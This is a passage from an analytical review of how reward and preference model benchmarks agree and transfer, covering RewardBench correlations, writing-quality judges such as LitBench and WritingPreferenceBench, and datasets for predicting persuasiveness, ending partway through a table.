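The two versions of RewardBench correlate more strongly across the 17 models than across the public ones, but much of that difference disappears when the controls are removed. The correlations are then 0.90 for the 17 models and 0.84 for the public ones. That difference is far too small to interpret with eight public models, because the interval for their correlation runs from 0.33 to 0.97. The public models also have more varied base models and training data, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had tuned to RewardBench. Metric capture is plausible, but a weaker correlation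 among public models isn't much evidence for it.

RM-Bench pairs correct answers with wrong ones written in more elaborate styles. Its correlation with RewardBench is 0.98 among the 17 models but practically zero among the eight public ones. The two Skywork models in the public group rank fifth and third on RewardBench but last and second-last on RM-Bench.

The 0.91 correlation for human votes depends on which models are included. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores lower than all eight models on RewardBench (85.2%) but higher than all eight on the human votes (65.3%). Adding it to the group lowers the correlation from 0.91 to 0.13.

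Across 31 leading open models, Liu and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlated positively with average scores on newer benchmarks. But when models improved from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench, their scores elsewhere sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes barely changed. Either range restriction or overfitting could explain this. Developers who pick from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard are therefore choosing within the range where its scores are least informative.

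Training data can also change the order of models. Three of Malik and colleagues' models started from the same version of Tulu and trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. Two trained on the Tulu preference mix and one on Skywork's smaller collection.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | 78.8 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
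| Tulu mix, another run | 78.7 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 58.8 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 59.5 |

Skywork's data raised accuracy on RewardBench by more than 8 points and lowered it on the human votes by more than 2 points. The two Tulu runs scored almost the same on both, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain either difference. On PPE's correctness items, though, the two Tulu runs differ by 2 points and the Skywork model falls between them, so the ranking depends on which Tulu run is used.

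*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 models on six measures and contains the largest reversal. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for second place on RewardBench 2 with 76.7%, but comes last on RMB and on both parts of PPE. Its 52.3% on the human votes is close to chance. I would want to know that everyone ran the model in the same way before concluding that it does well on one kind of test and badly on others. The RewardBench 2 score is identical to the one Malik and colleagues published, and the other scores may come from different code.

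ArmoRM scores 59.7% on JudgeBench in Liu and colleagues' table but 53.2% in Wang and colleagues', a difference of about 23 pairs if both used the 350-pair set. Researchers who combine scores from several papers can therefore mistake differences in software or test versions for disagreement between benchmarks.

### Agreement about models and agreement about texts

A correlation can measure how similarly two benchmarks rank models, or how similarly one model and a group of people rank texts. These two correlations can differ greatly. For example, if two benchmarks both score model A slightly above model B, they rank the models identically, even if both models are barely better than chance.

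*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the second kind of correlation. The benchmark tests whether judges can tell how well a response follows instructions, such as a word limit or a required tone. It has 842 tasks, and for each one a single language model wrote eight responses, so that differences in general writing ability would matter less. Two annotators, or evaluation scripts where available, checked each response against a list of the task's requirements. The researchers ranked one response above another only if it met every requirement that the other met and at least one more. People then reviewed these pairs and removed some, such as those in which the lower-ranked response had the better style or format. About 71% of the pairs remained, an average of 11 per task.

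Wen and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ-b between each judge's ranking and this reference ranking within each task, then averaged the results. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the top score in the RewardBench 2 paper (84.1%), averaged only 0.133. If no scores tie, a τ of 0.133 means ordering about 57% of the ranked pairs as the reference does. It was still the best of the dedicated preference models they tested. Gemini 3 Flash, a general chatbot asked to compare the responses two at a time, averaged 0.513.

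The leaderboards nevertheless agree quite well. The table shows four preference models with scores on both benchmarks.

| Model | RewardBench 2, % | IF-RewardBench, mean τ-b |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 0.133 |
| LMUnit-Qwen-2.5-72B | 82.1 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 0.124 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 56.3 | 0.040 |

Only one of the six pairs of models changes order between the two leaderboards, so their Kendall correlation is 4/6, or 0.67. Four models are too few to estimate how well the benchmarks agree in general, but they show that two benchmarks can rank models similarly even when every model correlates only weakly with the reference rankings of texts.

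The Skywork model's correlation of 0.133 on IF-RewardBench contrasts with its result on RewardBench 2's instruction-following items, where it picked the right response out of four 66.3% of the time. The RewardBench 2 items use requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u, whereas IF-RewardBench includes style, social context and requirements from earlier in a conversation. Longer conversations can't explain the whole gap, because the model's correlation was only 0.153 on single requests. IF-RewardBench's removal of pairs with conflicting differences in quality probably matters too. A model trained on general preferences can often use such differences to choose the response people like better, but they give it little help on these items. The low correlation shows that the model is poor at ranking responses by how well they follow instructions, but doesn't measure how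 well it predicts which response people would prefer overall.

### Benchmark agreement testing

Creators of new benchmarks often cite a high correlation with an established one as evidence that theirs works. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call this benchmark agreement testing and note that it has no standard procedure. The conference version of their paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, analyses more than 40 language model benchmarks and finds that often overlooked choices of method can significantly change the result. Two such choices affect the correlation between the same two evaluations in the RewardBench 2 scores. It is 0.89 or 0.46 depending on whether the controls are included, and 0.89 or 0.56 depending on whether the measure is Pearson's or Spearman's.

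In *Benchmark^2*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure several properties of benchmarks, including how closely their rankings of models agree. They tested 11 language models on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and calculated each benchmark's average Kendall rank correlation with the others in its domain. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.79, even though the models varied widely in size, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. These benchmarks test chatbots' answers, so the figures don't carry over to preference models, but they show that even benchmarks of the same subject often rank models differently.

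The benchmark with the lowest average agreement with the others, the 2024 American mathematics competition AIME, received the highest overall quality score of the 15. Model scores ranged widely, from 0% to 53%, and larger models rarely failed questions that smaller models from the same family answered correctly. A new test that measures something other tests don't will also disagree with them, so a benchmark creator who discards tests with low agreement may discard the most informative one.

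Qian and colleagues also measured how consistently a single benchmark ranks models. They repeatedly drew random samples of items, ranked the models on each sample and calculated the average Kendall correlation between the rankings. For shortened versions of the benchmarks, the average was 0.76 in mathematics and 0.58 in the knowledge domain. If samples from the same benchmark correlate at only 0.58, a correlation of 0.6 with a different benchmark of similar length is not evidence that the two measure different things.

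For preference models, a sensible procedure would run every model with the same code, report Spearman's or Kendall's correlation alongside Pearson's, and give separate results for the strongest models. Researchers can resample whole families of models instead of individual ones to get an interval that accounts for related models. EvalBuilder's check on held-out models is also worth copying. If a benchmark's creators choose items because they reproduce a known ranking of ten models, agreement on those ten is weak evidence that the benchmark will agree with the original on an eleventh.

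### What high and low correlations can mean

Two benchmarks may agree because both measure what people value, or because they have the same flaws. RM-Bench takes its prompts from the same pool as RewardBench, so a model that happens to do well on those subjects can score higher on both. This overlap makes a high correlation less informative, as does using one language model to label both benchmarks. Shared prompts don't guarantee agreement, though, as the near-zero correlation among the eight public models shows.

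Two benchmarks can correlate highly even when one is biased towards particular models. *LiveBench* (2024), a chatbot test with automatically checked answers, correlates at 0.88 with Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges the answers. Yet two versions of GPT-4 did substantially better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench. *LiveBench* attributes this to GPT-4's known bias as a judge. Favouring a few models barely affects the overall correlation, but it could easily change which model ranks first.

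Two benchmarks with no prompts or labellers in common can still rank models similarly because of a shortcut, such as favouring longer text. Suppose the preferred text is the longer one in 60% of pairs on both benchmarks, and the models differ mainly in how strongly they favour length. Both benchmarks will then rank the models by that bias, so their rankings will correlate highly. To check for this, a researcher can split each benchmark into pairs where the preferred text is longer and pairs where it is shorter. If the ranking from the first group on one benchmark agrees with the ranking from the second group on the other, length can't explain the agreement.

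Low correlations also have several possible causes, and noise is the first to rule out. Suppose a benchmark's reliability, R, is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. If the errors on two benchmarks are independent, the correlation we observe is approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If a group of models has true accuracies that average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, testing them on 350 pairs gives each score a standard error of 2.4 points. If the models' results on individual items have a correlation of 0.6, as in the image-recognition example, about 1.5 points of that error affects the differences between models. The reliability is then 2²/(2² + 1.5²), or about 0.63. Two such benchmarks would correlate at only about 0.63 even if they measured the same ability.

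The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human votes is only 0.46 across 14 models. Sampling error does little to explain why it is so low, because both evaluations have enough items to keep that error small relative to the differences between models. With so few models the correlation is very uncertain, but if it really is that low, the most likely reason is that the two evaluations measure different things.

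A benchmark's mix of items can also determine how models rank. Tulu's training data gave better results than Skywork's on RewardBench 2's factuality items, but worse results on Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. Between Malik and colleagues' best models built on Tulu 3 8B, the gaps were 11 points on factuality and 22 points on Focus. Both orders are valid, and a developer should give more weight to the items closest to the intended use.

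Overall scores aren't enough to identify which items cause a reversal. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that helps find them. Given a description of a use, it retrieves relevant items from many benchmarks, so that people can see which subsets or question framings change the order. If the reversal comes from items with doubtful labels, it reflects the benchmark more than the models. If the labels look sound, the researcher can ask readers from the intended audience to judge the pairs on which the two models disagree. A few hundred such judgements would show which model to use for that audience, which correlations between existing benchmarks can't show.

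## Do models of writing quality carry over to other kinds of writing?

Three projects on modelling writing preferences use different people's judgements. LitBench uses Reddit readers' votes, the Writing Quality Reward Model learned from professional writers' edits, and WritingPreferenceBench uses annotators trained with a scoring guide. If preference models learn something general about good writing, a model trained on one of these kinds of label should also predict the others well.

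| | LitBench | LAMP, the training data for the Writing Quality Reward Model | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in a pair | Two stories that people wrote for one prompt | An AI-written paragraph and an expert's edit of it | Two AI-written texts for one request |
| Length | 550 words on average | 150 to 400 words | Medians of about 800 to 1,300 words |
| Genres | Short stories | Fiction and non-fiction | 51 categories, from poems to product manuals |
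| Preferred text | The one with more upvotes | The edited one | The one that annotators scored higher |
| Size | 43,827 training pairs, 2,480 test pairs | 1,282 pairs, 1,000 of them for training | 1,800 test pairs |

Each kind of label has its own weakness. Upvotes pool many readers' opinions, but people also vote for social reasons, and older stories have had longer to collect votes. An edit shows what a professional would change, but the original is always AI-written, so a model can score well by spotting features typical of AI text. A scoring guide makes annotators more consistent by giving them shared criteria, but other readers may not value the same things.

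### Reddit votes

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from ideas that others post. They kept stories with at least ten upvotes, and paired two stories only if one had at least 25% fewer upvotes than the other. The winner, the story with more upvotes, also had to be the newer one, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer. The winner was still the longer story in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side. Without that step, a trained model strongly preferred longer stories.

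All the training stories date from before 2023 and all the test stories from 2023 onwards. This split rules out copied stories and tests the model on later writing. But both sets come from the same forum, where voting habits stayed much the same, and a regular contributor could have stories in both.

A scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B and a generative judge that gave only its verdict were each right on 78% of the test pairs. Among untrained judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 73%, while GPT-4.1 scored 70% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 58%. The margin of error around 78% would be about ±1.6 points if the pairs were independent. It is somewhat wider because the 2,480 pairs draw on only 3,543 stories, and *EnGRICH* (2026), which reuses the test, notes that some comparisons are repeated.

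The trained models' 5-point lead over Claude is probably real, but they had learned from tens of thousands of votes from the forum used in the test, while Claude had only a prompt. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, the winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, and seldom lost because of grammatical mistakes. A model that learns to reward twists and punchlines will do well on r/WritingPrompts, but might do badly at predicting the preferences of an editor who is tired of them.

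The researchers also tested the scalar model on new stories and new readers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowd workers from the US and UK compared the story that the scalar model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude's choices matched the workers' no better than chance.

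This 57% isn't directly comparable with the 78% on LitBench, because it counts individual choices, whereas LitBench's labels pool many readers' votes. The 21-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost in moving to AI-written stories. If 58% of readers with a preference had chosen the story the model ranked higher in every one of the 40 pairs, the model would have matched the majority every time. If readers had been unanimous on each pair, it would have matched the majority on only 58% of them. To know which case is closer to the truth, we would need the share of pairs on which most readers agreed with the model.

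The study gives some evidence, but not strong evidence, that a model trained on Reddit votes carries over to AI-written stories and paid readers. The best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair for the model to get right, and two stories picked at random would presumably give agreement closer to 50%. The sample is also small, with about 460 judgements but only 40 pairs. The margin of error is about ±6.5 points if judgements of the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, and about ±9 if the correlation is 0.3. At ±9, the interval would just include the 50% agreement expected by chance.

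### Expert edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained Writing Quality Reward Models on paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had then edited to remove clichés, clumsy sentences and needless explanation. Both versions of each paragraph have a quality score from 1 to 10. The most accurate model was trained on both the scores and the pairs of original and edited paragraphs. It is built on ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

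They tested it on five sets of pairs. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two systems not trained on the edits: Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and Skywork's general-purpose 8B model.

| Test set | Texts compared | Pairs | Writing Quality Reward Model | Pangram | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human against AI | 1,120 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
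| Art or Artifice | Long texts, at least one by AI | 144 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| LAMP | AI drafts and expert edits | 1,206 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 |
| Style Mimic | Two texts by people | 300 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 34.0 |
| LM Arena | Two texts by AI, judged by a crowd | 1,959 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Mean of the five | | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 60.5 |

The reported accuracy of 74% gives each test set equal weight, although one is nearly 14 times the size of another. Weighting every pair equally gives 70%. More importantly, an AI-text detector that doesn't measure quality gets every Synthetic Mirror pair right, so the reward model's 99.8% on that set may show only that it can recognise AI text. Without that set, its mean across sets falls to 68%. Another of the sets, LAMP, is the source of the model's training data, so only three sets test whether it generalises.

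Style Mimic is the most informative of those three. Each pair contains a passage by an award-winning author and an imitation by a student on a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing course. Looking for AI habits therefore can't help much, and Pangram does no better than chance. The reward model was trained only on AI paragraphs and their edited versions, yet it picked the preferred passage about two times in three. The margin of error is at least ±5 percentage points, and wider if the 300 pairs share a small number of original passages.

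On LM Arena, where ordinary users chose between chatbots' answers, the model matched 51% of their choices, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's labels may be noisier than the experts'. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o3, with no special training, matched 60% of the same labels. On LAMP, the model does better than o3, which agrees with the experts on only 41% of pairs. It looks as though the experts and the crowd have partly different preferences, and learning the experts' preferences does little to help a model predict the crowd's.

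To test the reward model in practice, the researchers took 100 AI-written drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. An editing model produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision, with three writers judging each set. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft.

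The comparison between the two revisions matters most here, because the same editing model produced both and they differ only in how the reward model scored them. The writers agreed with the reward model's order 66% of the time overall, and agreement rose with the difference in score. They preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time for scores within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time for scores more than three points apart. A developer can therefore treat small differences in score as ties.

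The model had not been trained on marketing copy, but the top-scoring revision ranked first there too. The test was otherwise close to the training data. The writers and the editors who produced the training pairs came from leading MFA programmes, and the editing model had learned from the same edits. Readers with a different background might have disagreed more.

A separate study, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), tested the Writing Quality Reward Model on text further from its training data. Professional copy-editors judged whether news articles and short answers to search questions were "slop", meaning low-quality text of the kind people associate with AI. The correlation between their labels and the model's scores was 0.25 for news and 0.15 for the answers. The two studies share an author, so this isn't a fully independent check, but the texts and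 labels were new.

The copy-editors' low agreement with each other may help explain those poor correlations. On news, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was −0.15, 0.29 and 0.06 for the three pairs of copy-editors, an average of about 0.07. If we treat that average as the reliability of one person's labels, even a perfect model could correlate with them at only about √0.07, or 0.26. Pooling three people's labels would raise the limit to about 0.4. This rough calculation suggests that 0.25 is not far below what such labels allow.

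The copy-editors agreed more on which passages had problems, so the number of marked passages is a fairer test. On news, texts with more marked passages tended to get lower scores from the model, with a correlation of 0.48. For the search answers, the correlation was only 0.19. The weaker result makes sense because the answers averaged 55 words, much shorter than any paragraph in LAMP. Factual errors were also among the best predictors of the "slop" label, and a small model trained on stylistic edits has no good way to check facts.

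### A scoring guide for 51 kinds of writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of genres and introduces WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models each wrote five texts for every request, and an automatic filter removed texts with serious errors. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

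In the January 2026 revision, scalar models average 52.7%, no better than chance, while generative judges that reason first reach 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative writing may require explicit reasoning, but their results are less clear-cut.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
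| Skywork Llama 8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 Qwen 2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The 81.8% figure comes from one judge in one language. The six generative results average 64.6%, and the four from the other two judges average about 58%. Comparing averages is fairer and gives a gap of 12 points rather than 29, and most of that gap comes from the same judge.

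At least one of the scalar models, RM-Mistral, performs above chance. It scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, which is almost nine standard errors above 50% and practically equal to the score of the larger DeepSeek-based judge. The four models' average of 52.7% is also about 2.2 standard errors above chance if the pairs are independent, even in the worst case, where all four models make identical choices.

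One of the English results for AceMath and Skywork Gemma was probably copied from the other by mistake. The two models have the same average and standard deviation, and the same accuracy in seven of the eight genres, to one decimal place. They differ only on functional documents, at 48.0% and 49.0%. Such a close match is unlikely, because AceMath is a small model for mathematics, Skywork Gemma is a much larger general one, and their Chinese results are quite different. We can't tell which model the numbers belong to. Leaving out both rows raises the scalar average from 52.7% to 54.7% overall, and from 52.3% to 57.9% in English.

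This mistake, if it is one, affects the conclusions. Ying and colleagues write that three of the four scalar models fall below 50% in their weaker language, but the table shows only two, the two with the shared row. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reprints the row as Skywork Gemma's result and uses it as a baseline.

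The reported swings between genres should also be read with caution. AceMath scores 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, which Ying and colleagues call a catastrophic failure. But the Chinese poetry set almost certainly has only 11 pairs, because 18.2% is 2/11 and nearly all the other reward models' scores on it are also multiples of 1/11. With 11 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 15 points. AceMath's 43-point swing is then the difference between 2 out of 11 and 8 out of 13, with a margin of error of about ±35 points, and the researchers singled it out because it was large.

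The same method gives a whole number of pairs for every Chinese genre. These numbers add up to 600 and reproduce the reported averages to within rounding, so the Chinese half of the table seems sound. The English half has another oddity besides the shared row. The leading judge's score of 85.9% on English scripts does not fit a set of 23 pairs, although every other reward model's score does. It could be an average over several runs or a typing error.

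Some differences between genres are larger than sampling error. Ying and colleagues prompted 14 general chatbots to act as judges, and the best was ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, which matched the annotators on 68.7% of English pairs. It matched them on 74.4% of pairs of functional documents but only 57.1% of pairs of humorous texts. Those percentages are consistent with samples of 242 and 205 pairs, which would give the 17-point gap a margin of error of about ±9 points. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 chatbots scored below 50%, and the average was 32%. With only 23 pairs, this could be partly chance, but it suggests that the chatbots share a preference in scripts that the annotators didn't have.

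Length may also affect the scores. Ying and colleagues describe the two texts in each pair as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long texts account for much of the difference. The preferred Chinese texts are also longer, but by a smaller margin. A judge that always picked the longer text might therefore beat chance, and its score would be a better baseline than 50%.

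Even after these corrections, success on general benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can judge prose. Skywork's 8B model scores about 93% on RewardBench, but 53% and 52% on the two halves of WritingPreferenceBench. Chakrabarty and colleagues found much the same with different texts and judges. The Skywork model they tested scored 54% on LAMP and 34% on Style Mimic, where it usually preferred the passage experts had rejected.

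The evidence does not support the claim that scalar models as a type are worse than generative models at judging writing. None of the four scalar models tested on WritingPreferenceBench appears to have been trained specifically on creative writing, and one was built for mathematics. Fein and colleagues trained a scalar model on suitable data, and it did as well as the best generative judge on LitBench. The WritingPreferenceBench results are what we would expect if training data mattered more than the form of the output.

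### Reasoning before the verdict

Results on LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench seem to conflict on whether a judge should write out its reasons first. On LitBench, adding written reasoning lowered the trained generative judges' accuracy from 78% to 72%, and larger reasoning judges reached only 74%. On WritingPreferenceBench, the leading model is a reasoning judge.

The LitBench comparison is better controlled, since both kinds of judge learned from the same votes. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which is correct on only 70% of the pairs when used as a judge itself. They may have copied its mistakes along with its reasoning, and their accuracy of 72% is close to GPT-4.1's. The way such judges are trained may add to the problem. If an explanation is 200 tokens long, the verdict is one of 201 predictions that count towards the loss, so the judge mostly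 learns to write like GPT-4.1 rather than to agree with readers.

There is also some evidence that judges' stated reasons have little to do with whether their verdicts are right. Fein and colleagues found that untrained judges were right 15 percentage points more often when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made hardly any difference. If readers vote for a story because it made them laugh, writing a paragraph on imagery and structure may make the judge less likely to choose that story.

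WritingPreferenceBench doesn't really test the same question, because its scalar and generative models differ in their training data and base models as well as in whether they reason. The three RM-R1 judges all reason before they answer, but the two built on 7-billion-parameter models are 25 points apart in English, so something other than reasoning must explain the difference. Ying and colleagues themselves found practically no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy among the prompted chatbots.

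The leading judge is worth rerunning with the two texts in both orders. The protocol description includes no such swap, and a judge that favours the first text can score far from 50% if the preferred text is usually in the same position.

A third result comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the expert edits, with and without explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in the style of two professional writers. The table gives mean accuracy, in percent, over their five test sets.

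| Training data | No explanations | Explanations as part of the input | Explanations as part of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 57.6 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| Pairs and quality scores | 60.6 | 69.4 | 68.9 |

Explanations helped a good deal, though not necessarily by making the model reason. The largest gain came when the model read explanations during training but had none at test time. For the models that wrote their own explanations, the paper's text places the explanation before the verdict, but the results table labels it as coming after, in which case it couldn't have influenced the verdict.

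The amount of data may explain some of the difference from LitBench. Chakrabarty and colleagues had only 1,000 edited paragraphs for training, so a written explanation of why the edit was better gave the model information it couldn't easily learn from the labels. Fein and colleagues had 43,827 pairs, enough to learn readers' taste directly, and GPT-4.1's explanations may have mostly interfered with that. Training on 1,000 LitBench pairs with and without these explanations would test this with little compute.

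The text a judge writes before its verdict may also affect its accuracy. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that first lists criteria for the request, such as atmosphere for a horror story or warmth for a greeting card, and then chooses between the texts. The criteria depend only on the request, so listing them doesn't commit the judge to either story before it chooses. It scored 80.7% on LitBench, about 3 points higher than any judge in the original study. However, it uses a newer base model, Qwen3 8B, and there is no version trained without criteria to compare it with, so the improvement could come from the base model.

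*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies judges that help to train text generators. It cautions against inferring the results of such training from a general claim that reasoning is unsuitable for judging creative writing. Its experiments don't show what people prefer, because they measure quality with another trained judge instead of human readers. For now, the results support only the limited conclusion that imitating a weaker judge's explanations can hurt when there are plenty of human labels.

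### Training on one source and testing on another

Work published in 2026 includes less cross-testing than one might expect. Wei and colleagues trained their judge on LitBench and about 6,000 preferences between short Chinese greetings, then tested it on the same two sources. It scored 99.4% on the greetings, which shows that one judge can learn two very different tastes, but not that either taste carries over to a third kind of writing. They also describe LitBench's labels as expert annotations, although they are Reddit votes. This error would make the 80.7% agreement with those labels look like agreement with professionals.

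*EnGRICH* comes closer to testing this. Its generative judges train on a mixture that includes LitBench's training pairs, which are based on Reddit votes, and its seven tests include both LitBench and the 1,959 crowd-labelled pairs from LM Arena. Because the mixture also contains other data, a good score on LM Arena wouldn't show that the Reddit votes were responsible. Comparing the LM Arena scores of judges trained with and without the LitBench pairs would show whether those pairs helped.

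None of these studies trains a model on Reddit votes alone and tests it on expert edits, or the reverse. The clearest test of transfer between kinds of label is therefore still the 2025 study, in which a model trained on expert edits fell to 51% on the crowd's choices.

The researcher should first cut each source to about 1,000 training pairs, because LitBench has more than 40 times as many as LAMP and its model might otherwise score higher just from having more data. WritingPreferenceBench has no training set, but 1,000 of its 1,800 pairs could serve as one. Training a model on each source from the same base, then testing all three models on every source, would give a transfer matrix like the one for the helpfulness datasets.

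The sources would still differ in text length, text origin and judges. Relabelling, as described earlier for the helpfulness datasets, could isolate the effect of the judges. Professional writers would choose between the stories in about 300 LitBench pairs, and the researcher would compare their choices with the Reddit votes and with the scores of a model trained on those votes. This would show whether a low score came from a difference in taste or from the model.

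## Do models of persuasiveness predict what persuades new people on new topics?

Persuasiveness is harder to test than writing quality. Quality is largely a matter of what readers think, so their opinions are a reasonable test of it, but they are a less reliable test of whether a text persuaded them. A voter can call a leaflet convincing and still vote the other way, or change their mind without admitting it. Researchers have trained models on ratings of arguments, the outcomes of online debates and measured changes in belief, but a model's success at predicting one of these is weak evidence that it can predict the others.

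### Ratings, online victories and changes in belief

Ratings are the cheapest data on persuasiveness to collect. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) describes several datasets of rated arguments. For UKPConvArg, annotators read about 16,000 pairs of arguments from debate websites and chose the more convincing one in each pair. For IBM-Rank-30k, which has 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, annotators said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument in a speech, whatever their own opinion, so they could answer without being persuaded themselves.

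Users of the Reddit forum Change My View post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta. The Winning Arguments dataset, published in 2016, contains replies that received a delta and unsuccessful replies to the same posts.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured belief change directly. They asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. They defined the persuasive effect as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

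A model trained on one of these targets can fail on another for several reasons. Annotators may give high ratings to a clear, familiar argument that changes few minds because most readers have already heard it. Deltas come from people who asked to be challenged and were willing to concede in public. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Winning Arguments that has one successful reply for every post. This version shows which reply won once somebody was persuaded, but not whether a given person would be persuaded at all. The dataset's original creators found the latter much harder to predict.

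How much a message changes people's beliefs also depends on what they believed beforehand. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. The same message will therefore look weaker when tested on people who already agree with it. Format matters too. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. About 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later, so a model trained on immediate changes could give high scores to messages whose effects fade quickly.

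### Splits by topic, audience and persuader

General tests of transfer hold out prompts, text generators or whole datasets. For persuasion, researchers must also decide which topics, people and persuaders to keep out of training.

| Held out of training | What success shows | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | The model does more than remember the strong arguments on each issue | The kind of reader and the persuader's habits |
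| Individual people | Predictions hold for other members of the same population | Opinions that are common in that population |
| A whole audience, such as voters in another country | The model captured something that persuades both groups | The topics and the persuader's habits |
| Persuaders, whether human writers or language models | The model does not rely on recognising particular writers | The topics and the audience |

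Holding out whole subtopics tests generalisation to new topics better than holding out single positions. Hackenburg and colleagues built part of their issue list by having GPT-4o write four positions on each of 90 subtopics, two left-leaning and two right-leaning. If a researcher held out single positions at random, most of them would be closely related to positions in the training data, and a fact about mortgage rates that works for one position would often work for another.

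Two audiences can differ in how far messages move them but agree on which messages move them most. One group may shift by 5 points on average and another by 12, while the same ten messages have the same order of effectiveness in both. A developer who only wants to choose the best message needs the ranking to carry over to a new audience, but someone forecasting a campaign's effect also needs the size of the shift to carry over.

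In a real campaign, the persuader, the issue and the audience are often all absent from the model's training data. A model that passes a separate test for each can still fail when all three are new, so at least one test should combine them.

### Rated arguments on unseen topics

The strongest evidence on new topics comes from ratings. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), which introduced IBM-Rank-30k, used 49 topics for training, 7 for tuning and 15 for testing. Scores from a fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.53 with the annotators' scores. Length alone predicted the ratings poorly, so the model had not simply learned to prefer longer arguments.

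These arguments are only 35 to 210 characters long. One highly rated example in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) reads in full, "racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor". A model that ranks such short arguments well on new topics may still be poor at judging a speech.

Fromm and colleagues trained a BERT model on each of four datasets and tested each model on all four, using different topics for training and testing. SwanRank's annotators rated how easily a reader could interpret an argument, while annotators for IBM-ArgQ and IBM-Rank answered the same question about recommending it to a friend. The figures are Pearson correlations with the annotators' scores.

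| Trained on | Arguments | UKPConvArg | SwanRank | IBM-ArgQ | IBM-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg | 1,052 | **0.19** | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
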